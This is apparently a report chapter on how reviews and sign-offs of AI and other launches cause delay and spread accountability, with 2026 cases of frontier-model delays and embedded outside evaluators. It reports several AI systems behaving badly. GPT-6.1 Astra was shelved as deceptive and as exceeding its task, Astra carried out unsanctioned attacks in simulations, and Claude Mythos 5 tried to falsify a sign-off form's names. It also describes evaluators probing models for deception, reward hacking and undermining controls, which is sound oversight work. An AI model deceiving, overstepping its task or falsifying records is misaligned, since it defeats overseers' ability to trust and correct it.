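Load is the share of the reviewer's available time that incoming work takes up. The formula assumes that one reviewer takes items in order, that items arrive at random, and that some take much longer to review than others. On average, a new item then has load ÷ (1 − load) items ahead of it, including the one under review, and each takes one review time to clear on average.

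| Load | Average wait if a review takes one day |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |
| 99% | 99 days |

A reviewer's load rises from 80% to 95% with only 19% more submissions, which could easily happen when engineers start writing code with AI. The wait becomes nearly five times as long even though the reviewer works at the same speed. A reviewer can't use spare time on a quiet Monday to review work that arrives on a busy Thursday, and at 95% load there are few quiet days to catch up.

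Real queues differ from the model. The average wait would be half as long if every review took exactly one day, and longer if submissions bunched up before a deadline. In both cases, the wait would still rise steeply near full load.

False holds lengthen the queue because the held items come back for another review. Suppose a reviewer at 80% load starts sending back one item in five for a second look. The load rises to 96%, and the average wait rises from 4 days to 24, even for items that pass the first time.

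The same arithmetic suggests some simple ways to shorten the wait. A reviewer at 95% load who handles 190 items in 200 working days could pass 30 low-risk items to an automatic check, which would cut the load to 80% and the wait from 19 days to 4. If two reviewers at 80% load shared one queue instead of keeping separate ones, the wait would fall from 4 days to 1.8. Hiring a second reviewer to share the work of one at 95% load would nearly eliminate the wait, though each would be idle about half the time. A manager who sees that idle time as waste will tend to reverse the change, which will bring the queue back.

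Committee schedules also add delay. If a committee meets once a month and teams finish their files throughout the month, a file waits half a month on average before anyone reads it. If the team can't answer a question at the meeting, the file waits another month. Meeting weekly shortens both waits, but hiring more members doesn't.

### When delay adds risk

Waiting can also create some of the danger that a review is supposed to reduce. There are three common arguments for this, and some have much better evidence than others.

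Review delays can lead to larger releases, because finished changes pile up until the committee meets and the team then releases them together. If each change has a 1% chance of being faulty, fifty changes contain half a fault on average, whether they go out together or one by one. But after a joint release, engineers have to search all fifty changes for the cause of a failure, and undoing the release also removes 49 changes that may be fine. DORA's survey supports this argument, though the survey has the weaknesses already described. The FCA also found that British financial firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. Those firms may simply have had better engineers or newer systems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

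The argument about security fixes is stronger because there is little doubt that a known flaw stays open until somebody installs the repair. When US government testers showed OpenAI how an attacker could take over ChatGPT Agent, the company fixed the flaws within one business day. If the fixes had waited for a monthly committee meeting, the flaws would have stayed open for about two weeks on average. Attackers have also become faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, calculated that for flaws attackers exploited, the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

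Rushing a fix is also risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Testing the update on a few thousand machines first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough to use in an emergency, so that there is no need for a separate route with fewer checks.

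The claim that slow reviews lead employees to use unapproved tools has the weakest evidence. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools, but many employers offered no AI tools at all, so the survey doesn't show that slow approval was the cause. The Amazon outage of March 5, 2026 followed a change that bypassed the approval process, but the reports don't establish that the engineer bypassed it because of the wait. A company could test the claim by checking whether unapproved use falls after it shortens its review queue.

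### Pahlka's argument about government

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and served as US deputy chief technology officer, makes the best-known case that accumulated procedure slows government AI. Pahlka's essay *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024) argues that rules become more rigid as they move down a bureaucracy. A law sets a broad goal, a department turns it into guidance, and an agency turns the guidance into a checklist. Officials at each level get into trouble for breaking rules but rarely for slow service, so they choose the strictest reading.

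Pahlka's book *Recoding America* (2023) describes software for GPS satellites that was slowed down by a component its builders believed they had to include. The law they thought required it never mentioned the component, which had begun as advice further down the hierarchy. Pahlka worries that the same will happen with AI safeguards. Agencies with few technical staff would use them to document compliance, while the public kept waiting for benefits under old systems that also make mistakes, which no AI risk assessment counts.

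Michigan's experience supports delaying a launch for review. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Checking a few hundred cases by hand before launch would have taken weeks and spared thousands of people false accusations. Some delay is also justified to protect people's right to be heard.

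Another reply is that safeguards can vary with a system's impact. Canada's scoring system requires little for low-impact systems and a human decision for high-impact ones. This answers part of the complaint, but officials who fear blame can still put a harmless system in a high-impact category.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Pahlka wants agencies to have more skilled staff of their own, and the kind of check that Michigan lacked needs skilled staff to run it. The GPS story shows that useless requirements exist and can be expensive, but it doesn't show what share of AI safeguards are useless. An agency could check its own process by listing every step, the exact text that requires it, and the last time the step changed a decision. Steps with no legal basis and no recent effect would be the obvious ones to suspend first.

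### Three delays in 2026

In 2026, three delays at frontier AI companies came with a stated purpose.

| | GPT-5.6 (June) | GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Anthropic's next model (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage affected | General release | Release, which OpenAI cancelled | Pretraining |
| Risk named | Misuse in cyberattacks | Deception and exceeding the assigned task | Theft of the model and poor alignment |
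| Who decided | OpenAI, at the US government's request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Use of the time | Trial with selected partners | Repair of the faults in later versions | Security and alignment work |
| Condition for ending | None stated | An unspecified "bar" | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest |

The US government's request that OpenAI slow the release of GPT-5.6 came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told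 the government which partners were taking part. The public accounts leave it unclear whether the government approved the customers or was only told who they were.

The arrangement also went beyond the executive order signed that month. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) explains that the order's voluntary testing takes place before other trusted partners get a model. The GPT-5.6 restriction applied after that point, to everyone who wasn't a trusted partner.

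OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and still let legitimate users do their normal work. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20. These partners could show how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, but they were badly suited to testing the safeguards against misuse, because the government and OpenAI relied on them not to attack. For that, OpenAI depended on outside testers, who kept trying to break the safeguards during the preview.

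OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, partly because it kept the model from people who defend computer networks. The company expected wider release "in the coming weeks". McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that it hoped for a couple of weeks if everything went well. Nobody publicly defined what that meant, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the preview ended because the model had passed a test or because enough time had gone by.

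OpenAI had planned to launch **GPT-6.1 Astra** in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its task without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

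Of the three cases where a review changed a decision, this is the clearest, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of test results. The decision was also expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI made it just before its developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it alone, when its competitors might choose differently.

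The benefit is harder to judge, because customers kept using the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute had just reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Holding back GPT-6.1 protected people only from whatever extra risk it posed compared with Astra.

OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, between two and seven weeks after the launch planned for October. OpenAI could show what the delay achieved by publishing all three models' results on the same two tests. Better results than GPT-6.1's would show that the repair worked, but GPT-6.2 should also do at least as well as GPT-6, since GPT-6.1 failed that comparison. However, a standard set by the previous model drops whenever a worse model is released.

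On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he gives two main aims, better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and says that no incident prompted the delay.

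Some reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), described this as a six-week release delay. But Amodei, as quoted in that article, described release delays separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited staff use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The difference matters for judging the delays because better classifiers protect the public from a finished model, while securing the weights before pretraining protects a model that hasn't been trained yet.

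*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These numbers measure effort, and outsiders would learn more about whether security improved if testers tried to steal a dummy set of weights before the delay and again at the end.

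Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but there is no public test for this, and the company alone decides what would satisfy it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the delay would set it back little. Nobody outside the company can rule that out without seeing the original schedule.

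Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without any progress would lose as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier, though work on existing models can continue. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

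*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. According to Nolan, Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. Outsiders can easily check a fixed waiting period, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has tested the model. It works as a review only if staff have tests to run during the wait and a bad result extends it.

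Amodei also suggests a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up. This would give companies a reason to finish the safeguards early, which a fixed waiting period doesn't. The test that ends the delay would also matter much more, since a company in a hurry would gain from an easy one.

### Approving too early or too late

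More time usually brings better evidence, but a reviewer who waits for it will delay some good products. Drug regulators have faced this trade-off for decades. They can approve a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects without any benefit, or reject one that does, which leaves patients untreated.

Drug trials are conventionally designed so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses American data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, then calculates the limit that would minimise the expected harm for each disease. That limit was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which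 is usually much less deadly.

The effect of moving the limit is easy to calculate for a single trial. The trial below is large enough that an effective drug has a 90% chance of passing at the usual limit.

| Limit | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting an effective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.2% | 16% |
| Usual | 2.5% | 10% |
| Lenient | 25% | 0.5% |

A regulator could instead use the lenient limit to save time. To keep the same 90% chance of approving an effective drug, the trial would need only about 36% as many patients, so it could finish much sooner. But the regulator would also approve one in four ineffective drugs, which only makes sense if the patients have little to lose.

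These results depend on how people value a month of life against a side effect, and on the probability, before the trial begins, that a drug works. Someone who thinks most new drugs fail should want a stricter limit than someone who expects half to succeed. The method's advantage is that it expresses these judgments as numbers that a critic can change.

The numbers don't carry over directly to AI. A drug mostly affects the patient who takes it, while a model that helps with cyberattacks can harm people who never used it. Nobody has burden-of-disease data for such harms. But the reasoning still counts against holding every product to the same standard. Software that detects strokes might justify an early, closely monitored release in hospitals with no specialist at night, since patients there go without its benefits each week it is delayed and the hospital can switch it off. A new model that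 might help someone make a virus calls for a much stricter limit, especially if an older, safer model can already do most of the same useful tasks.

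## Who answers for a reviewed decision

Whoever sets a strict limit for a risky model, or a lenient one for a useful product, should have to answer for it later. A review can help by recording who decided and on what evidence. But it can also involve so many people and documents that nobody seems responsible for the decision.

Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a decision and can face consequences for it. This shortens the definition that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Both parts matter because a spokesperson can explain a failed launch without having had any say in it, and a company can dismiss a junior engineer without explaining why one engineer's mistake could do so much damage.

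### Many signatures

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to work out who is responsible for the result. Thompson would judge each person by what they contributed, what they should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejects blaming the person at the top, which ignores what that person knew and could have changed, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats everyone alike, whatever they did.

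Suppose five people sign off on the invented hiring tool. An engineer confirms that it runs, a lawyer reads the contract, a privacy officer checks the data, and a tester compares its scores for men and women. The head of the product signs last, after seeing the other four signatures. When the tool turns out to reject older applicants, each specialist can truthfully say that their own check was sound, and the head of the product can point to the specialists' approvals. Nobody was assigned to check whether the four reviews together covered the risk. Investigators could still use Thompson's questions to work out who was responsible, but only if someone had recorded what each signature meant.

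### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, so researchers can test whether a second signature improves safety. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, 3,563 of which required a double check.

Only 36 of those doses, or 1%, got an independent check. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a calculation. Where the hospital required a double check, doing one was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Few of these doses went without a check, so the estimate is imprecise and a useful effect is still possible.

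When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. People may check more carefully when they asked for the check themselves. Or careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes anyway.

In a small randomised trial, Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in simulated treatments. Among nurses working alone, 54% noticed that a medicine was in the wrong vial and 9% noticed that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight. Among pairs of nurses, all noticed the wrong vial and 33% noticed the wrong dose. Two people can therefore catch more errors than one, but Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm in practice.

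Gerry Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) is closer to Thompson's concern. Hospital staff told Armitage that a second check can reduce people's sense of responsibility, that juniors defer to seniors, and that checking becomes automatic. Interviews can't show how many errors these problems cause. But the records in Westbrook's hospital would contain two signatures whether the second nurse worked out the dose or just agreed with it, and a software company's approval log has the same weakness.

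### The completed form as a defence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law doesn't make clear what counts as obeying it. After the American civil rights laws of the 1960s, employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these measures worked and others were mostly for show. Edelman argued that courts gradually came to accept the existence of these measures as evidence of fair treatment.

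*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer was fair because it had structures such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies, without examining whether those structures worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the people suing had little power.

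A company sued over its hiring tool could use a New York City bias audit for the same defence, although the city's law doesn't require any particular score. A frontier developer could say it had followed its own framework. Both documents are evidence of what the company did, but a court or regulator should still ask what result would have made the company stop.

Some evidence suggests that making someone responsible works better than adding activities such as training. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training and evaluations aimed at managers' bias did the least to increase the share of white women and Black people in management. Employers that made particular staff or a committee responsible for diversity had the broadest gains, and their other programmes also worked better. Part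 of the difference may be that these employers cared more about diversity to begin with.

### Blame for the last person, or for nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure even if the operator had little control. In her analogy, the operator protects the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

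A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 fits this description in part. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's inattention was the probable cause, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

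Vasquez did fail at the job, but people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The criminal case dealt with the driver's mistake and left others to examine the company's decisions.

Human approval of AI work can create the same problem. If an engineer has to approve 300 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 96 seconds. If one breaks a website, the log contains the engineer's name but not the name of the manager who set the workload. Before blaming a reviewer, an investigator should find out whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to reject the change.

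Dan Davies describes the opposite outcome in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organisation hands a decision to a rule or process, so the employee who hears a complaint can't change anything and the complaint never reaches anyone who can. Davies calls this an "accountability sink". In one of the book's examples, airline staff in Amsterdam in 1999 followed government instructions and put 440 squirrels that had arrived without the right papers through a shredder.

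Elish and Davies both argue mainly from cases, which show that these patterns exist but not how common they are. A company could look for an accountability sink in its own review by tracing twenty complaints about launches and counting how many reached someone who could change the decision or the rule behind it. But fixed rules also stop officials from favouring friends, and they do less harm if someone is allowed to make exceptions and must explain each one.

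### Bagley's case against procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that more procedure can make government agencies less legitimate and more vulnerable to capture by industry, although American lawyers assume the opposite. People judge an agency partly by whether it gets things done, so one that follows every step but achieves little loses public trust. Procedures can also make capture worse, because companies with money for lawyers are best placed to use them, and any delay helps whoever benefits from the current rules.

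Pahlka worries about officials who turn flexible rules into rigid ones, while Bagley objects mainly to the lawyers and judges who keep demanding more rules. Applied to AI, Bagley's argument implies that a long review could favour the largest developers, which can afford the paperwork, and leave the public no safer. The argument is legal and historical, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

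Nobody can hold an official to account later without records, reasons and a right to object. The Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how these work together. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said the government needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The law required reasons and a record of the decision, and it let opponents sue. The documents showed that Ross had wanted the question before he looked for a justification. The Court found that the stated reason seemed "contrived", and the census went ahead without the question.

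That case strongly supports the duty to give honest reasons, but it does little to justify a fourth committee meeting or a form that nobody reads. Bagley wants lawyers to stop assuming that each added procedure is worthwhile, but doesn't propose abolishing all procedure. The two positions are compatible if a review keeps the steps that let someone reconstruct and challenge a decision, and keeps other steps only if their results justify them.

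### The unpublished American framework

The White House's framework for testing frontier models is hard for outsiders to judge by any of these standards. The June executive order names the general subject of the tests, the models' cyber abilities. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that when the White House announced on August 3, 2026 that the framework was finished, it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date. Outsiders therefore can't compare the test with a stated risk, or learn what result would lead the government to object.

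Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big developers have read the framework, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. This lends some support to Bagley's concern about well-placed companies, although here the advantage comes from secrecy, and a published procedure would reduce it.

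Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the nonprofit's account of the case, argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies can release products. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them about the framework. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

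The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes a September agreement between the government and the nonprofit, but on October 30 the government refused to release the main documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven pages, and another seven are a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority for the programme. The government argues, among other things, that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. As of November 6, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's arguments.

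The other 28 records are messages to AI companies listing the "trusted partners" the government had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest dates from June 25. The names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. If the descriptions of these records are accurate, the government decided which customers could have the model, which is more power than testing a model and offering advice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A customer the government does not clear may have no formal decision to challenge.

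The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres don't need the developers' money, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the government.

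Pressure of that kind is a current concern. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report informally to a White House office. Informal instructions leave few records, so it would be hard to establish later who had told a tester to hurry or drop a finding.

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test, and attackers could learn which abilities the government can't detect. But the White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what happens after a bad result and how a company or customer can object. It could also publish how many models it has tested and how often the testers found a serious problem. If a model with a dangerous ability got through, the public would then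 at least know whether the NSA, the White House or the developer was responsible for stopping it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices in autumn 2026. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The main terms differ between the two companies.

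| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 | November 13 |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they may see | Much of what an employee can see, using internal tools | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI's alignment tests on trained models |
| What they may publish | Their conclusions, without a company veto | Reports, including the limits on their work | Independent findings |
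| What the company may remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay | Confidential information; it may also ask for a delay |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators instead see the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require redactions.

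METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders couldn't check much of the reasoning behind them. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

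METR's right to disclose the redactions reduces this problem. Its report lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report earlier in the year, it read the full text and could assess the redactions in a way that readers of the redacted version can't. Its assessment included whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them.

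At OpenAI, each evaluator works within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire and METR among the evaluators, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, which is close to measuring the tests' detection rate.

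Apollo is looking for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is essential. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite answer. If Apollo had no right to explain such limits, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

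Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. That criticism is fair on access, but it is less clear which arrangement will produce better evidence, since complete data on a narrow question can be more useful than wide access to redacted material.

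Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't fine it or stop a launch. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not intended to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful accountability. In this report's terms, these reviews are advisory, and the companies remain responsible for their releases. A company that answers criticism of a launch with "METR looked at it" would be citing the existence of a review instead of answering for its own decision. It could avoid this by publishing a reply to each finding, naming the executive who accepted or rejected it.

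An evaluator's independence also depends on who can end the arrangement. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest. But both companies still choose which evaluators to admit, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

The state laws add two sources of information that don't depend on an invitation. One is the critical safety incident report, which gives officials a date and an event they can trace back to the review that should have prevented it. But the report comes after the harm or a serious warning. California also exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes only an anonymised summary, so outsiders may never connect an incident with the decision that allowed it.

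California's whistleblower rules can bring a decision to light even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the state's attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, and the developer may not retaliate. If a manager overrules a safety team and launches a dangerous model, such a report may be the only way an official learns of it.

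The law also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and at least every quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except those accused in them. This addresses one of Thompson's excuses, because a director who has received a warning can't later plead ignorance.

The protection has gaps, and an employee worried about flattery in a chatbot or bias in a hiring tool may not qualify for it. The rules cover employees, so they probably wouldn't cover an evaluator whom METR employs and Anthropic hosts. A whistleblower can also report only what they know. If the company never recorded who overruled the safety team, the attorney general would have to reconstruct the decision from memories and old messages.

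### What a sign-off record should contain

A useful record lets someone who wasn't there find out who decided, what they knew and what they chose to do about it. The invented example below uses the hiring tool's earlier risk statement.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Item and version | Applicant ranking tool, version 4.2, for office jobs |
| Risk | The tool may rank applicants over fifty below equally qualified younger ones |
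| Person who decides | The head of hiring products, by name, appointed before testing began |
| What each reviewer checked | Tester: 2,000 matched pairs of applications. Lawyer: the sales contract only |
| What nobody could check | Shortlists from real employers |
| Result | Older applicants reached the shortlist 93% as often as younger ones; the limit was 95% |
| Decision and reason | Launch postponed for retraining, because the result missed the limit |
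| Objections | The head of sales called the limit too strict; the decider disagreed, in writing |
| When the approval ends | After any retraining or new type of job, and in any case after a year |
| Where to object | An address for applicants, and the person who can change a result |

The third entry matters most. Several people can sign, but each should sign for a specific claim, and one person with the power to refuse approval should answer for the whole decision. The record should also list anything that person asked for and didn't get, such as more time or access to data. Otherwise the company could appoint a powerless manager to take the blame if something goes wrong.

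The person who answers for a reviewed decision should know about that duty before seeing any results. In a review of psychological experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully if they learn in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who learn this after making up their minds tend to defend their decision. A signature that a company collects on launch day therefore comes too late to improve the decision.

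The entry on when the approval ends follows a proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also recommend that an audit report give its scope, its reasoning and a level of assurance, meaning how much the auditors verified themselves and how much they accepted from the company. An internal record should include the same distinction, because "the tester measured 93%" is better evidence than "the vendor reported 93%".

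The names and times should come from the company's login system, because people under pressure can backdate a form or fill in a false name, as Claude Mythos 5 once tried to do. Corrections should appear beside the original entries instead of replacing them.

In British banking, a person named as responsible for something can face consequences when it goes wrong. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He could not pass that responsibility to the supplier. The case shows that regulators can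 trace responsibility in a project involving many people, though one fine five years later doesn't show that the rules prevent failures.

Named owners may also become too cautious, since a bad launch can end a career and a needless delay rarely does. The record should therefore cover decisions to delay as well as approvals, and a person who postpones a harmless product for three months should have to explain why. Someone outside the project, such as a board member or an auditor, could read a random sample of records every quarter. The sample should include launches that went well, since some of them may have followed an overruled warning.

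## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop a review

A company that has measured how often a review catches problems and how long it delays work can estimate whether the review is worth doing. The estimate will be rough, but people who disagree about the review can at least use it to find out which number they disagree about.

### A worked example

The invented company has 200 launches a year, ten of which have a serious flaw. Its review prevents 3.9 of the ten, according to the prevention formula. Suppose each flaw that reaches the public costs $400,000, including the harm to people outside the company. Each review takes $3,000 of staff time and delays the launch, which costs another $10,000. The company also scores launches for risk, and the 40 with the highest scores include seven of the ten with flaws. All these figures are invented.

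| | Review all 200 | Review the riskiest 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws prevented | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Harm avoided | $1.56 million | $1.09 million |
| Staff time | $0.60 million | $0.12 million |
| Delay | $2.00 million | $0.40 million |
| Net result | Loss of $1.04 million | Gain of $0.57 million |

Reviewing everything prevents more flaws but loses money because of the other 160 launches. Reviewing those costs $2.08 million and prevents 1.2 flaws, which is about $1.8 million for each $400,000 of harm avoided. A manager who compared only "review everything" with "review nothing" would drop the review and give up the $0.57 million gain.

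### Which assumptions would reverse the result

The cost of a flaw matters most.

| Cost of one flaw | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under $0.19 million | Review nothing |
| $0.19 million to $1.78 million | Review the riskiest 40 |
| Over $1.78 million | Review all 200 |

If a flaw costs $1 million, reviewing everything prevents more harm than the reviews cost, but reviewing only the riskiest 40 is still better. Showing that a review's benefits exceed its costs is therefore not enough to justify its current scope.

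An average cost per flaw can also mislead when one flaw is far more expensive than the others. If even one of the three flaws in the lower-risk group would cost more than about $4.6 million, the company should review all 200 launches.

Even if delay cost nothing, reviewing the lower-risk 160 would take $480,000 of staff time to avoid about $467,000 of harm. If reviewers found every flaw put before them, the full review would still only about break even.

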